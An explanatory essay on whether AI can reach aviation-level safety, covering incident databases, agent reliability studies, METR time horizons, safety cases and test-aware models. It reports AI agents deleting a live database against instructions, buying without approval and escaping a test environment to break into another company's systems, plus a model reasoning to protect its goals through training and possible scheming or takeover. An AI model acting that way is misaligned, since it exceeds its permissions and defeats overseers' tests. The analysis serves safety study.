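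Raw incident counts can be misleading. In one test case, researchers searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged an American user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. For 2024 they found two entries and counted two cases. For 2025 they found 12 entries and estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 entries described individual people, three described safety tests, and three covered many users at once. One of those last three drew on an OpenAI statement about its users, which presumably supplied most of the total, so the count rose several thousandfold largely because of what one company chose to disclose.

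Seven submitters supplied more than 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). The database has fields for the developer, the deployer and the people harmed, but none for how much people used the system. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that such databases over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. Both companies have a very large number of users, so the ranking is weak evidence of whose systems are more dangerous.

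The entries also contain too little detail for anyone to work out causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that they lack activity logs, system details and information about the system's tools, all of which the developers can collect. Air accident investigators get comparable data from flight recorders.

New laws will only partly fill the gap. The EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement to combine the reports or publish them. California's law and, from 2027, New York's apply to a few developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a system. Neither law requires the reports to be published. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction had a reporting duty specific to AI.

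### Do agents behave the same way twice?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrowed ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering to test agents more thoroughly than a single success rate allows. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

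Each agent attempted every task five times, with randomness in its answers reduced where the developer allowed it. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail a fifth of the time, changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were. The researchers grouped twelve measures into four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time? | Low for all models, and smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better |
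| Robustness | Does it still succeed if a tool fails or the wording changes? | Most coped with failed tools and new formats, but rewording still threw many of them off |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence reveal when it will fail? | Confidence now matches average success better, but on GAIA newer models are no better at telling their successes from their failures |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Newer models break fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds are the most common violation |

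The overall score averages the first three. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically 1% of the time would still score highly. Over 24 months of releases, the overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy improved much more.

So reliability did not rise as fast as capability, but "reliability" has a special meaning here. In the usual engineering sense, an agent that completes more tasks is more reliable, but Rabanser and colleagues wanted measures that do not depend on accuracy. They score an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is how often it succeeds. An agent that fails all five attempts scores 1, as does one that succeeds in all five, while an agent that succeeds in three out of five scores 0.04. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it three times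 in five has therefore become more useful but less consistent. The flat reliability trend is compatible with agents failing less often than they used to, but it does mean that people still can't easily tell which attempts will fail.

Until AI agents always succeed, one that always fails on the same recognisable tasks is much easier to use safely than one that fails just as often at random. Rabanser and colleagues accept that inconsistency would disappear if agents never failed, but answer that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

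The tests are also far too small to establish a low failure rate. Even if an agent had succeeded in all 130 attempts (26 tasks with five attempts each), the 3/n rule would only show that it fails no more than once in 43 attempts. The real bound is weaker because repeated attempts at one task are not independent. The study also used only one set of supporting software for each benchmark, and another AI model judged which rules the agents had broken.

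### Tasks that take a person 27 hours

METR, a research non-profit, publishes the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. It pays skilled programmers to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve of each agent's success rate against the human time. An agent's time horizon is the human time at which its curve falls to 50%.

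GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes, measured by how long the work would take a person. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. An agent usually finishes the work several times faster than a person would, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

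Half the time is a poor success rate for work that nobody checks, so it is natural to ask how long a task the same model could complete 99% of the time. The simplest assumption is that the agent has the same chance of going wrong in every hour of the task, like a radioactive atom that may decay at any moment. Its chance of completing a task of t hours is then 2^(−t/27), and the longest task it completes with probability p is:

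27 × log₂(1/p) hours

For 99%, log₂(1/0.99) is 0.0145, which gives 0.39 hours, or about 23 minutes. For 99.9% the answer is a little over two minutes.

A constant failure rate is plausible because a long task is a chain of steps, and a mistake at any of them can ruin the result. The philosopher Toby Ord once proposed it as the default and thought it fitted METR's data reasonably well. But in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he now accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who found that for every model the chance of failing per hour falls as tasks get longer. It follows that, for a given 50% horizon, agents do worse on short tasks than they would at a constant rate.

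METR's 80% horizons support Ord's correction because they are shorter than a constant failure rate would predict. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, so a constant rate would put its 80% horizon at 44 minutes, but METR's figure was 25 minutes (quoted by tdo, 2025, in *tdko's Shortform*). For Claude Opus 4.5, a constant rate would give 93 minutes, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a measured value of 27 minutes.

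A mixture of easy and hard tasks could explain this, even if each task had a constant rate. METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, and never solved another third. Much of the uncertainty about whether it would succeed therefore came from differences between tasks, rather than from chance variation between attempts at the same task.

The table converts a 27-hour horizon in three ways. The second row uses the typical rate of decline that Ord reports, and the third uses the kind of curve METR fits, with the steepness implied by GPT-5's two horizons.

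| Assumption | 80% success | 99% success | 99.9% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant chance of failing per hour | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| Declining chance of failing per hour | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 2 seconds |
| METR's kind of curve | 4.9 hours | 6 minutes | 20 seconds |

The three estimates are within about a factor of two of each other at 80%, but at 99.9% the longest is nearly 80 times the shortest. Ord notes that two curves fit the existing data about equally well but differ twentyfold at 99%, and he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". The 23-minute figure is best treated as optimistic.

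METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. (If one task in 100 is impossible because of a design mistake, no agent can score above 99%.) METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. If that is right, and the rate of failure is constant, each tenfold cut in failures takes 3.3 doublings, or about a year. A model that completed 27-hour tasks 99% of the time would then be about 22 months away. With the declining rate, it would be about three years away. Either pace would be much faster than aviation's progress, but nobody has measured the trend at 99%, and rare faults are usually the slowest to find.

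### How solid are the horizons?

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 27 hours could mean anything from 12 to 62. METR's earlier set of 228 tasks also had few long ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a central estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November update added longer tasks.

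Short tasks have a different problem, which matters more for the conversion. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that, for tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, the time needed hardly predicts how hard the task is for an AI, so a 23-minute task may be little harder for an agent than a three-minute one. METR had no valid measurement of human time for 29% of the tasks, so it used an expert's estimate.

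Horizons on real work are much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents complete tasks for the company's researchers without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. A 27-hour horizon would imply success on 93% of three-hour tasks if the failure rate were constant. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring a training run to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

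OpenAI's figures are also evidence against a constant failure rate. With a constant rate, agents that complete 46% of tasks of one length should complete 21% of tasks twice as long (0.46²), but in OpenAI's figures they complete 35%. Depending on which of the three curves is right, the improvement since March corresponds to the horizon doubling every three to seven and a half months. METR's figure of 3.6 months falls within that range, so these figures don't show whether progress on real work is slower. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

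*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar comparison at 80% success. After adjusting for ambiguous tasks, it puts the horizon on real internal work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, compared with METR's figure of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take people who are new to a project, and someone who knows the project well works faster. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Agents did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

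### A failed task is not an accident

If the failure rate is constant, a 27-hour horizon means an average of one failure per 39 hours of task time. It would be meaningless to call an aircraft system 26 million times as reliable because it meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

A failed task is usually a program that did not pass a test. The user notices, tries again or does the work by hand, and no one is hurt. In flying, a closer equivalent would be an abandoned landing. The hours also differ, because one figure counts the human labour that the agent replaces and the other counts time in the air. Test designers also choose tasks that the best models still fail and write harder ones when the models catch up, whereas airlines do not pick harder flights as their safety improves.

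Even completed tasks can carry risks. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline's AI agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check. Nothing goes wrong because the caller is the real customer, but an impostor could get a booking changed in the same way. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

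Estimating an accident rate from a task failure rate also requires knowing how often a failure goes uncaught and does serious harm. An agent that fails once in 100 tasks causes one accident per million tasks if one failure in 10,000 is harmful, and one per 1,000 tasks if one failure in ten is. The share of failures that are harmful depends on what people let the agent do and whether anyone reviews its work, so it can rise even while the agent improves. Neither the incident lists nor the benchmarks measure this share. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database after being told not to, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's approval. Such cases prove that the share is above zero, but nobody has published how many tasks agents completed without such an incident.

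## Where does the comparison between AI and high-risk engineering hold, and where does it fail?

People who expect AI to become as safe as flying rely on four premises, though few of them state all four:

1. People have reached very low failure rates in other dangerous activities.
2. The conditions that made this possible exist for AI, or people can create them.
3. People can count AI's failures and learn from them, as investigators do with crashes.
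4. There is time to learn before a failure does harm that nobody can repair.

Yann LeCun expects long refinement to make AI safe, so his argument depends on having enough time for it. Sam Altman wants the industry to learn quickly from each accident, which assumes that people will survive the accidents and understand them. Dario Amodei and David Robinson want to create the conditions for safety that AI lacks, through a regulator like the FAA or through layers of safeguards. Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that engineers learn from failure, but thinks they will not get a second chance with the most capable systems.

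The low failure rates are real, but people who cite them choose examples that became safe. Rockets have been in development for about as long as jet airliners, yet a far larger share of their flights still fails. So the comparison with AI depends on the conditions that produced the low rates. In aviation, these were heavy use, failures that leave evidence, honest reporting, stable designs, and someone with the power to ground the fleet.

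### Models that last only months

AI companies replace their main models within months, while an airliner design stays nearly the same for decades. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains how this weakens the safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers write one for a design they have specified in detail and then keep fixed, but developers of language models discover much of what a model can do only after training it. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not learn when the model changes.

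People often argue that AI faults can be repaired faster than aircraft faults because a fix can reach every copy of a model at once. After the Aloha accident of 1988, the FAA took about 22 years to issue its rule on widespread metal fatigue. If an AI fault harms someone once in a million uses, and people use the model ten million times a day, the fault causes about ten cases of harm a day. That adds up to about 20 cases if the developer repairs it after two days, and 7,300 if the repair takes two years.

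Being able to repair or withdraw a model quickly is an advantage, but it applies only to models that run on the developer's own computers. A developer who lets people download a model cannot repair or withdraw their copies. A quick repair also may not work, as Waymo found with school buses, and every repair creates a new version that may have its own faults.

Engineers can carry lessons from one model to the next by turning each failure into a test that every later model must pass. Such a test catches the same symptom but may miss the same cause when it produces a different symptom, so engineers still need to monitor models after release. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and found that no more than a tenth linked their safety claims to monitoring in use.

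### Copies that share their faults

Every copy of a model has the same faults. Suppose a serious fault has a 1% chance of getting into a system. If 10,000 machines each face that risk independently, about 100 of them will have the fault. If they all run one model, there is a 99% chance that none has it and a 1% chance that all 10,000 do. The expected number of faulty machines is 100 either way, but machines running the same model could all fail on the same day, and a spare copy would be no use as a backup.

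Identical copies of a model are also easy to test in parallel, and the results apply to all of them because software doesn't age as the Aloha fuselage did. If 10,000 copies each complete ten test tasks an hour, they will finish 3 million in 30 hours. By the 3/n rule, 3 million tasks without a failure support a claim of at most one failure per million tasks *of the kind tested*.

That last condition limits what parallel testing can achieve. Let u be the share of real tasks that are unlike anything in the tests. After n clean tests, the evidence supports a failure rate no lower than about:

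3/n + u

If one real task in 1,000 is of a kind that was never tested, the model might fail on every such task, so its failure rate could be about one in 1,000 even after 3 million tests without a failure. Running more copies of the model reduces the uncertainty about the kinds of task that were tested, but leaves the risk from untested kinds unchanged.

### Tasks with no clear limits

For a general-purpose system, nobody knows u. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, notes that people can type almost anything into such a system, so no finite set of tests can cover all its uses. Navaie therefore treats aviation's target of one catastrophe per billion flight hours only as an analogy. AI has no historical accident rates to start from, its failures are hard to define in advance, and the conditions keep changing.

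Navaie answers that medicine has a similar problem. A clinical trial cannot include every kind of patient, but it still makes a claim about a drug much easier to check. The aviation principle that can carry over to AI is that worse and less reversible failures require stronger evidence. The comparison with trials is fair, although a trial tests a fixed drug for a stated disease, with an agreed measure of success. An AI system has equivalents of these only if someone narrows its use.

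In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried such narrowing on an invented company, RobotCorp. The company makes robots that work beside people and wants to use an AI model, Gemini 2.5.

1. The team first considered general use throughout the company. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its model was not capable of harmful scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its users don't share. But that case covered use inside Google, and the team took it to address only harm above $1 billion. RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million and the risk of injury very low.
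2. The team then limited the model to writing code for the product developers. It also widened the safety case to include the way RobotCorp checks its code and the robots' surroundings, and added controls there.
3. Even so, the team did not have enough evidence to approve the model. It changed the decision from whether to deploy the model to whether to pay for better controls and more evidence.

Narrowing the use made an impossible safety argument possible, partly because there was less to prove. The exercise had no real robots or data, so its result is evidence about the method, not about Gemini. Narrowing also gives up some of the flexibility that makes a general model attractive. Dobbe goes further and suggests that a simpler, purpose-built model is the logical choice for many safety-critical jobs.

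### If the last model was safe

Lee and colleagues describe a common way of reasoning about updates. A company has used two versions of a language model safely for more than a year, and the next version does at least as well on the same safety benchmarks, so the company infers that it is safe too. They warn that the strength of this inference depends on how much the tests cover, and that it cannot guarantee how the model will behave in future.

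The company's inference from the old model's record assumes that the new model is no worse. The record therefore cannot make the company more confident in the new model than it is that the change did no harm. Only the benchmarks support the belief that the change did no harm, and they mostly measure known problems.

Growing capability weakens the inference further. If a model cannot break into computers, the fact that it never has is no evidence about how a successor that can will behave. The Therac-20's good record similarly depended on interlocks that the Therac-25 did not have. People also tend to give a more capable model longer tasks and more access, so the new model faces situations that the old one never did.

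Boeing reasoned in the same way about MCAS, telling regulators that the system had already performed well on a military tanker, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026). *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies show the same "false assurance from prior success", because each release without a disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter standards. It recommends that companies treat earlier releases as precedent rather than proof, and produce new safety evidence for each more capable generation.

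That rule is right for severe harms, but for frequent, minor failures it would waste useful evidence. If an airline's new booking agent has the same abilities and access as the old one, the old agent's rate of wrong refunds is a reasonable first estimate for the new one, and the airline can correct that estimate after a few weeks of use.

In another approach that Lee and colleagues describe, a company compares a new model with widely used ones such as ChatGPT and concludes that it is acceptable if it scores as well on safety benchmarks. But a widely used product isn't necessarily safe, and the studies in their review often didn't state what was known about the safety of the system used for comparison. Chains of medical devices, each judged "equivalent" to an earlier one, had the same weakness.

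Lee and colleagues' own case study shows how weak such evidence can be. A government pilot replaced one of two human reviewers of tenders with GPT-4o. On 200 invented tenders, pairs of humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and pairs of one human and the AI 2.8% of the time. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new arrangement is no worse. But if each tender counts as either consistent or inconsistent, 200 tenders are too few to rule out that the mixed pairs' true rate of inconsistency is nearly twice that of the human pairs. Consistency also doesn't establish accuracy, since two reviewers can agree on the wrong score.

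### Models that may recognise a test

An AI model might behave better because someone is testing it, which a wing or a valve cannot do. In October 2026 the safety laboratory Apollo Research reported that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will affect later models (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). The model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

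Engineers have dealt before with machines that detect when they are being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which researchers discovered by measuring the exhaust during ordinary driving. People had written this deception into the software, where investigators could eventually find it, but a language model could learn to deceive in training without anyone programming it to.

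A passed test is weaker evidence of safety the more likely a dangerous model is to pass it. Suppose that an assessor thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that a harmless model would always pass.

| Chance that a dangerous model would pass | Chance that a model is dangerous after passing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 10% |

In the last row, the assessor has learned nothing from the test. Navaie goes further, writing that an apparent pass may be evidence of deception. That is true only if a deceptive model is more likely to pass than an honest one, for instance because honest models make more visible mistakes. Otherwise, a pass is weak evidence of safety or no evidence.

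Several kinds of evidence could still count:

- **Many varied tests.** A model that hides a dangerous tendency has to recognise every test. If it recognises 99% of them, misses the rest at random and misbehaves whenever it misses one, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 300.
- **Ordinary use.** People can make tests resemble real work, or examine records of real work. This is how researchers caught Volkswagen, but it would not catch a model that misbehaves only when a rare opportunity arises.
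- **The model's reasoning and internal workings.** Apollo's finding is about what GLM-5.3 reasoned, not only what it did. Such evidence is useful while models reason in words that people can follow, which may not last.
- **Limits on what the model can reach.** If a system has no connection to outside networks, it cannot send data out, whatever its aims are.

The limits themselves need testing. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on an incident in July 2026, when AI agents under evaluation combined several security flaws to escape their test environment, then broke into another company's working systems. But engineers understand network security much better than they understand a model's aims, so a safety case that relies on tested limits is stronger than one that relies on good behaviour.

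Training a model not to scheme can make the evidence about whether it schemes harder to interpret. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo that cut measured scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The drop could mean that the model schemes less or that it more often recognises that it is being tested. Testers need a way to tell these explanations apart before they can treat the lower figure as a failure rate.

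### Counting failures and learning from them

A law could require companies to publish how many tasks their agents attempt, a number needed to calculate the rate of harm. It could also copy aviation's rules on reporting. *Beyond Training* (2026) endorses a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to keep incident reports under the EU's AI Act separate from legal liability and to have an independent authority carry out investigations. It adds that aviation accepts some failures but invests heavily in learning from each one, and that the people who govern AI have not yet committed to doing the same.

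A harder objection, from Barkett and colleagues, is that it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or just normal variation, whereas engineers could inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion. Software can also cause harm without anything that looks like an accident. Kroll and colleagues describe software that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. It measured illness by past medical costs. Black patients typically cost less than equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated their needs. No component failed, and the harm became visible only when researchers compared groups of patients.

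AI failures are easier to investigate than crashes in one respect. If a developer keeps the logs and the exact version of the model, engineers can repeat an incident thousands of times with small changes. These tests can show which instructions or tools make the failure more likely, but they may not show why. Engineers can therefore fix a failure in one situation without knowing where else it will appear.

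### Has AI safety neglected safety engineering?

Some critics think AI researchers have exaggerated how different their technology is from earlier ones. Kroll and colleagues argue that AI systems are "not so novel nor resistant to assessment", and that researchers ignore decades of work on why complicated systems fail. That work examines organisations, incentives and communication as well as machines, whereas AI companies mostly try to improve the model or add filters to it.

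Dobbe makes a similar criticism of the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote in 2025. The report concluded that the best methods for reducing AI risk still had serious limits and that they offered none of the numerical estimates or guarantees available in other dangerous industries. Dobbe finds this unsurprising, because the experts concentrated on technical fixes to the model and safety is a property of the whole system. Dobbe also applies what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility": physical materials limit what engineers can build, but people can keep adding functions to software until nobody understands it. Dobbe regards general-purpose AI as the extreme case and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron.

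The phrase is too strong if it means that no general model can be part of a safe system. A hospital could use one to draft letters that a doctor checks. But Dobbe is right that the hospital needs evidence about the letters, the doctor and the time available for checking, and that a developer's safety score for the model cannot replace that evidence.

Researchers at the main AI companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute have adopted the safety case from safety engineering, often pointing out that the nuclear and aviation industries use it. Engineers in those industries start the safety case when design begins and update it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues find that AI developers mostly start theirs after training and use it to argue that the finished model shows no dangerous behaviour. An aero-engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and the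 final tests are one check among many. AI developers who leave out the practices that made safety cases useful cannot rely on the reputation those practices earned.

AI companies could adopt several practices from high-risk engineering now. They can keep a log of every known hazard and who is dealing with it. They can remove hazards where possible, for example by leaving material about weapons out of the training data, before turning to filters. They can also record which risks remain and who accepted them. Mathematical proofs of correctness will probably transfer less well, because large neural networks are too complicated for existing methods.

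AI researchers can fairly reply that engineers cannot list the hazards of a system whose abilities they discover only after training it. Older safety methods also rarely had to deal with a machine that might work against its own tests. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about future AI disasters as a distraction from systems already in use. This position is odd given the history of their own field, since the American missile programmes adopted system safety because waiting for accidents was unacceptable.

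The critics' strongest point concerns independent checking, and it holds however novel AI is. Navaie looked at ten papers on making AI systems do what people intend. Nine discussed their own limitations in some depth, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. Ten papers are a small sample, but the upper end of Navaie's 95% range for the share of papers citing such a check is only 28%.

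Barkett and colleagues suspect that AI companies are already drifting toward lower safety standards, as NASA did, but admit that the companies' revisions to their safety policies could also reflect learning from experience. They suggest checking whether the revisions follow new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or rivals' releases, which would suggest drift.

### What nuclear comparisons are good for

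Hatz sorts the 43 works in the review of nuclear analogies into four groups by topic: the early years of the technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The last group is the most relevant to accident rates, and Hatz calls it quite optimistic. Its proposals include making developers prove that their risks are below a set limit, creating a single outside body to audit them, and agreeing in advance which incidents they must report.

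These works recommend practices that nuclear regulators use, but they do not show that the practices would give AI a comparable accident rate. The review cannot settle that question either, because it covers how researchers use the comparison.

Finding where the comparison fails can lead to a better proposal. Many writers have proposed an international agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material. Critics answer that inspectors can find uranium far more easily than software. Some researchers therefore suggest tracking the specialised chips that AI needs, which are physical objects from a few suppliers.

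AI and high-risk engineering don't have to be as similar to justify a warning as they do to justify reassurance. If AI companies share even one of NASA's weaknesses, that is enough to warn that they may ignore near misses. But anyone who argues that AI will become as safe as flying has to show that AI shares all of aviation's important strengths.

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) argues that AI developers should build human values into training from the start instead of correcting a finished model, and it uses nuclear history as a warning. In its account, early reactors had dangerous designs with safety devices added on, and engineers looked for inherently safe designs after those devices failed in exceptional conditions such as those at Chernobyl. This simplifies the history, since most reactors in use today still depend on added safety systems. Leveson and Feakins give similar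 advice. However, nuclear engineers knew what physical property would make a reactor safer, and nobody has found the equivalent for AI.

### Failures that nobody could learn from

All this learning requires people to survive the failure. Barrett and colleagues break down the argument of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* into four claims about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human:

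- Developers can reach it with current methods.
- Those methods will not give it aims compatible with human survival.
- It would be able to overpower human control.
- The first lethal failure would be final, with no useful warning beforehand.

The conclusion follows only if all four claims are true. If each claim has a 50% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the conclusion has about a 6% chance (0.5^4), which would still be far too high for any aviation regulator. If each has an 80% chance, the conclusion has a 41% chance. Barrett and colleagues don't estimate these chances. They suspect that nobody could answer every serious objection to the argument, and they cite a RAND study on how hard it is to establish that AI would cause human extinction. But showing that extinction is not inevitable doesn't show that the risk is small.

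The last claim weakens the comparison with flying the most. If it is true, there can be no accident record for the failure that matters most, because either it hasn't happened or nobody has survived to record it. A long record without extinction would also be weak evidence of safety, since it would come from systems that were not capable enough to cause extinction.

Critics can answer that smaller failures will come first. The agents that broke out in July 2026 and GLM-5.3's reasoning about its training are the sort of warnings they would expect, and people survived both and could study them. Both cases count against the idea that AI will hide every sign of trouble until it is too late. They are weaker evidence about more capable models, which may hide such signs better. We also hear only about the cases that someone noticed.

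Evidence about a failure that has never happened must come from studying the steps that would lead to it. Testers can measure whether AI models try to escape, whether they are able to, and whether people notice in time. Risk analysts used this method to estimate the risk of reactor accidents in 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Their estimate was probably several times too low, and a similar error would matter much more if people could not recover from the first accident.

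### How much time is there?

Aviation took about half a century to cut the risk of a flight 39-fold. AI could become safer faster because people use it so much and can change it so quickly, but its capabilities are also growing fast. American investigators published their findings on the missing Boeing door-plug bolts about a year and a half after the accident. In that time, at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that AI agents can handle would grow about 32-fold. If an AI accident took as long to investigate, companies would be using very different models by the time the findings came out.

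Regulators can sometimes act before they have a full explanation, as the FAA did when it grounded similar Boeing 737s within a day of the door-plug accident. AI may also help speed up investigations, and a company that needs more time can delay its next release.

Competition makes delay harder. Hatz describes Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite its extreme secrecy. Ord concludes that an AI developer should not put off safety work until just before it builds a very powerful system, because rivals close behind would leave it little time. Hatz also reports a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, in which spending on safety can increase danger by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner.

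Barkett and colleagues recommend releasing AI in stages and requiring evidence of safety before each one, so that the timing depends on what people have learned instead of on a set date. They also recommend that the people who can stop a release be different from those who approve it. The evidence requirement would give developers time only if their competitors had to follow it too.

### Four uses of AI compared

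The comparison with aviation fits some uses of AI much better than others. Driverless taxis come closest to meeting its conditions, although frequent updates make their past safety a weaker guide to their future safety. Learned components in aircraft would join an industry that already has investigators, confidential reports and strict control of changes, but they have hardly any service record yet. General-purpose agents are used on an enormous scale but have few of those institutions. Diagnostic software has a regulator and a defined task, but a wrong diagnosis may not be discovered for years, if ever.

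The entries in the table are judgements, not measurements. The last two rows cover conditions that aviation could take for granted.

| Condition | Driverless taxis | Learned components in aircraft | Diagnostic software | General-purpose agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy use that people can count | Yes for Waymo, which publishes its mileage | Not yet | Partly, with few public figures | Heavy use, but no public count of tasks |
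| Failures leave survivors and evidence | Yes | Usually | Partly, as many errors stay hidden | Usually so far, but perhaps not for the worst failures |
| People report failures honestly | Mostly, though Cruise left out a key fact | Yes, through existing schemes | Partly | Rarely, as legal duties are narrow |
| The design stays stable | Partly, with frequent updates | Yes, if regulators require fixed models | Partly, with some changes approved in advance | No |
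| Someone can stop its use | Yes, as California did on freeways | Yes | Yes | Partly, as nobody can recall downloaded models |
| The task has clear limits | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Only if the user narrows it |
| It behaves the same when tested | Probably | Probably | Probably | Doubtful for the most capable models |
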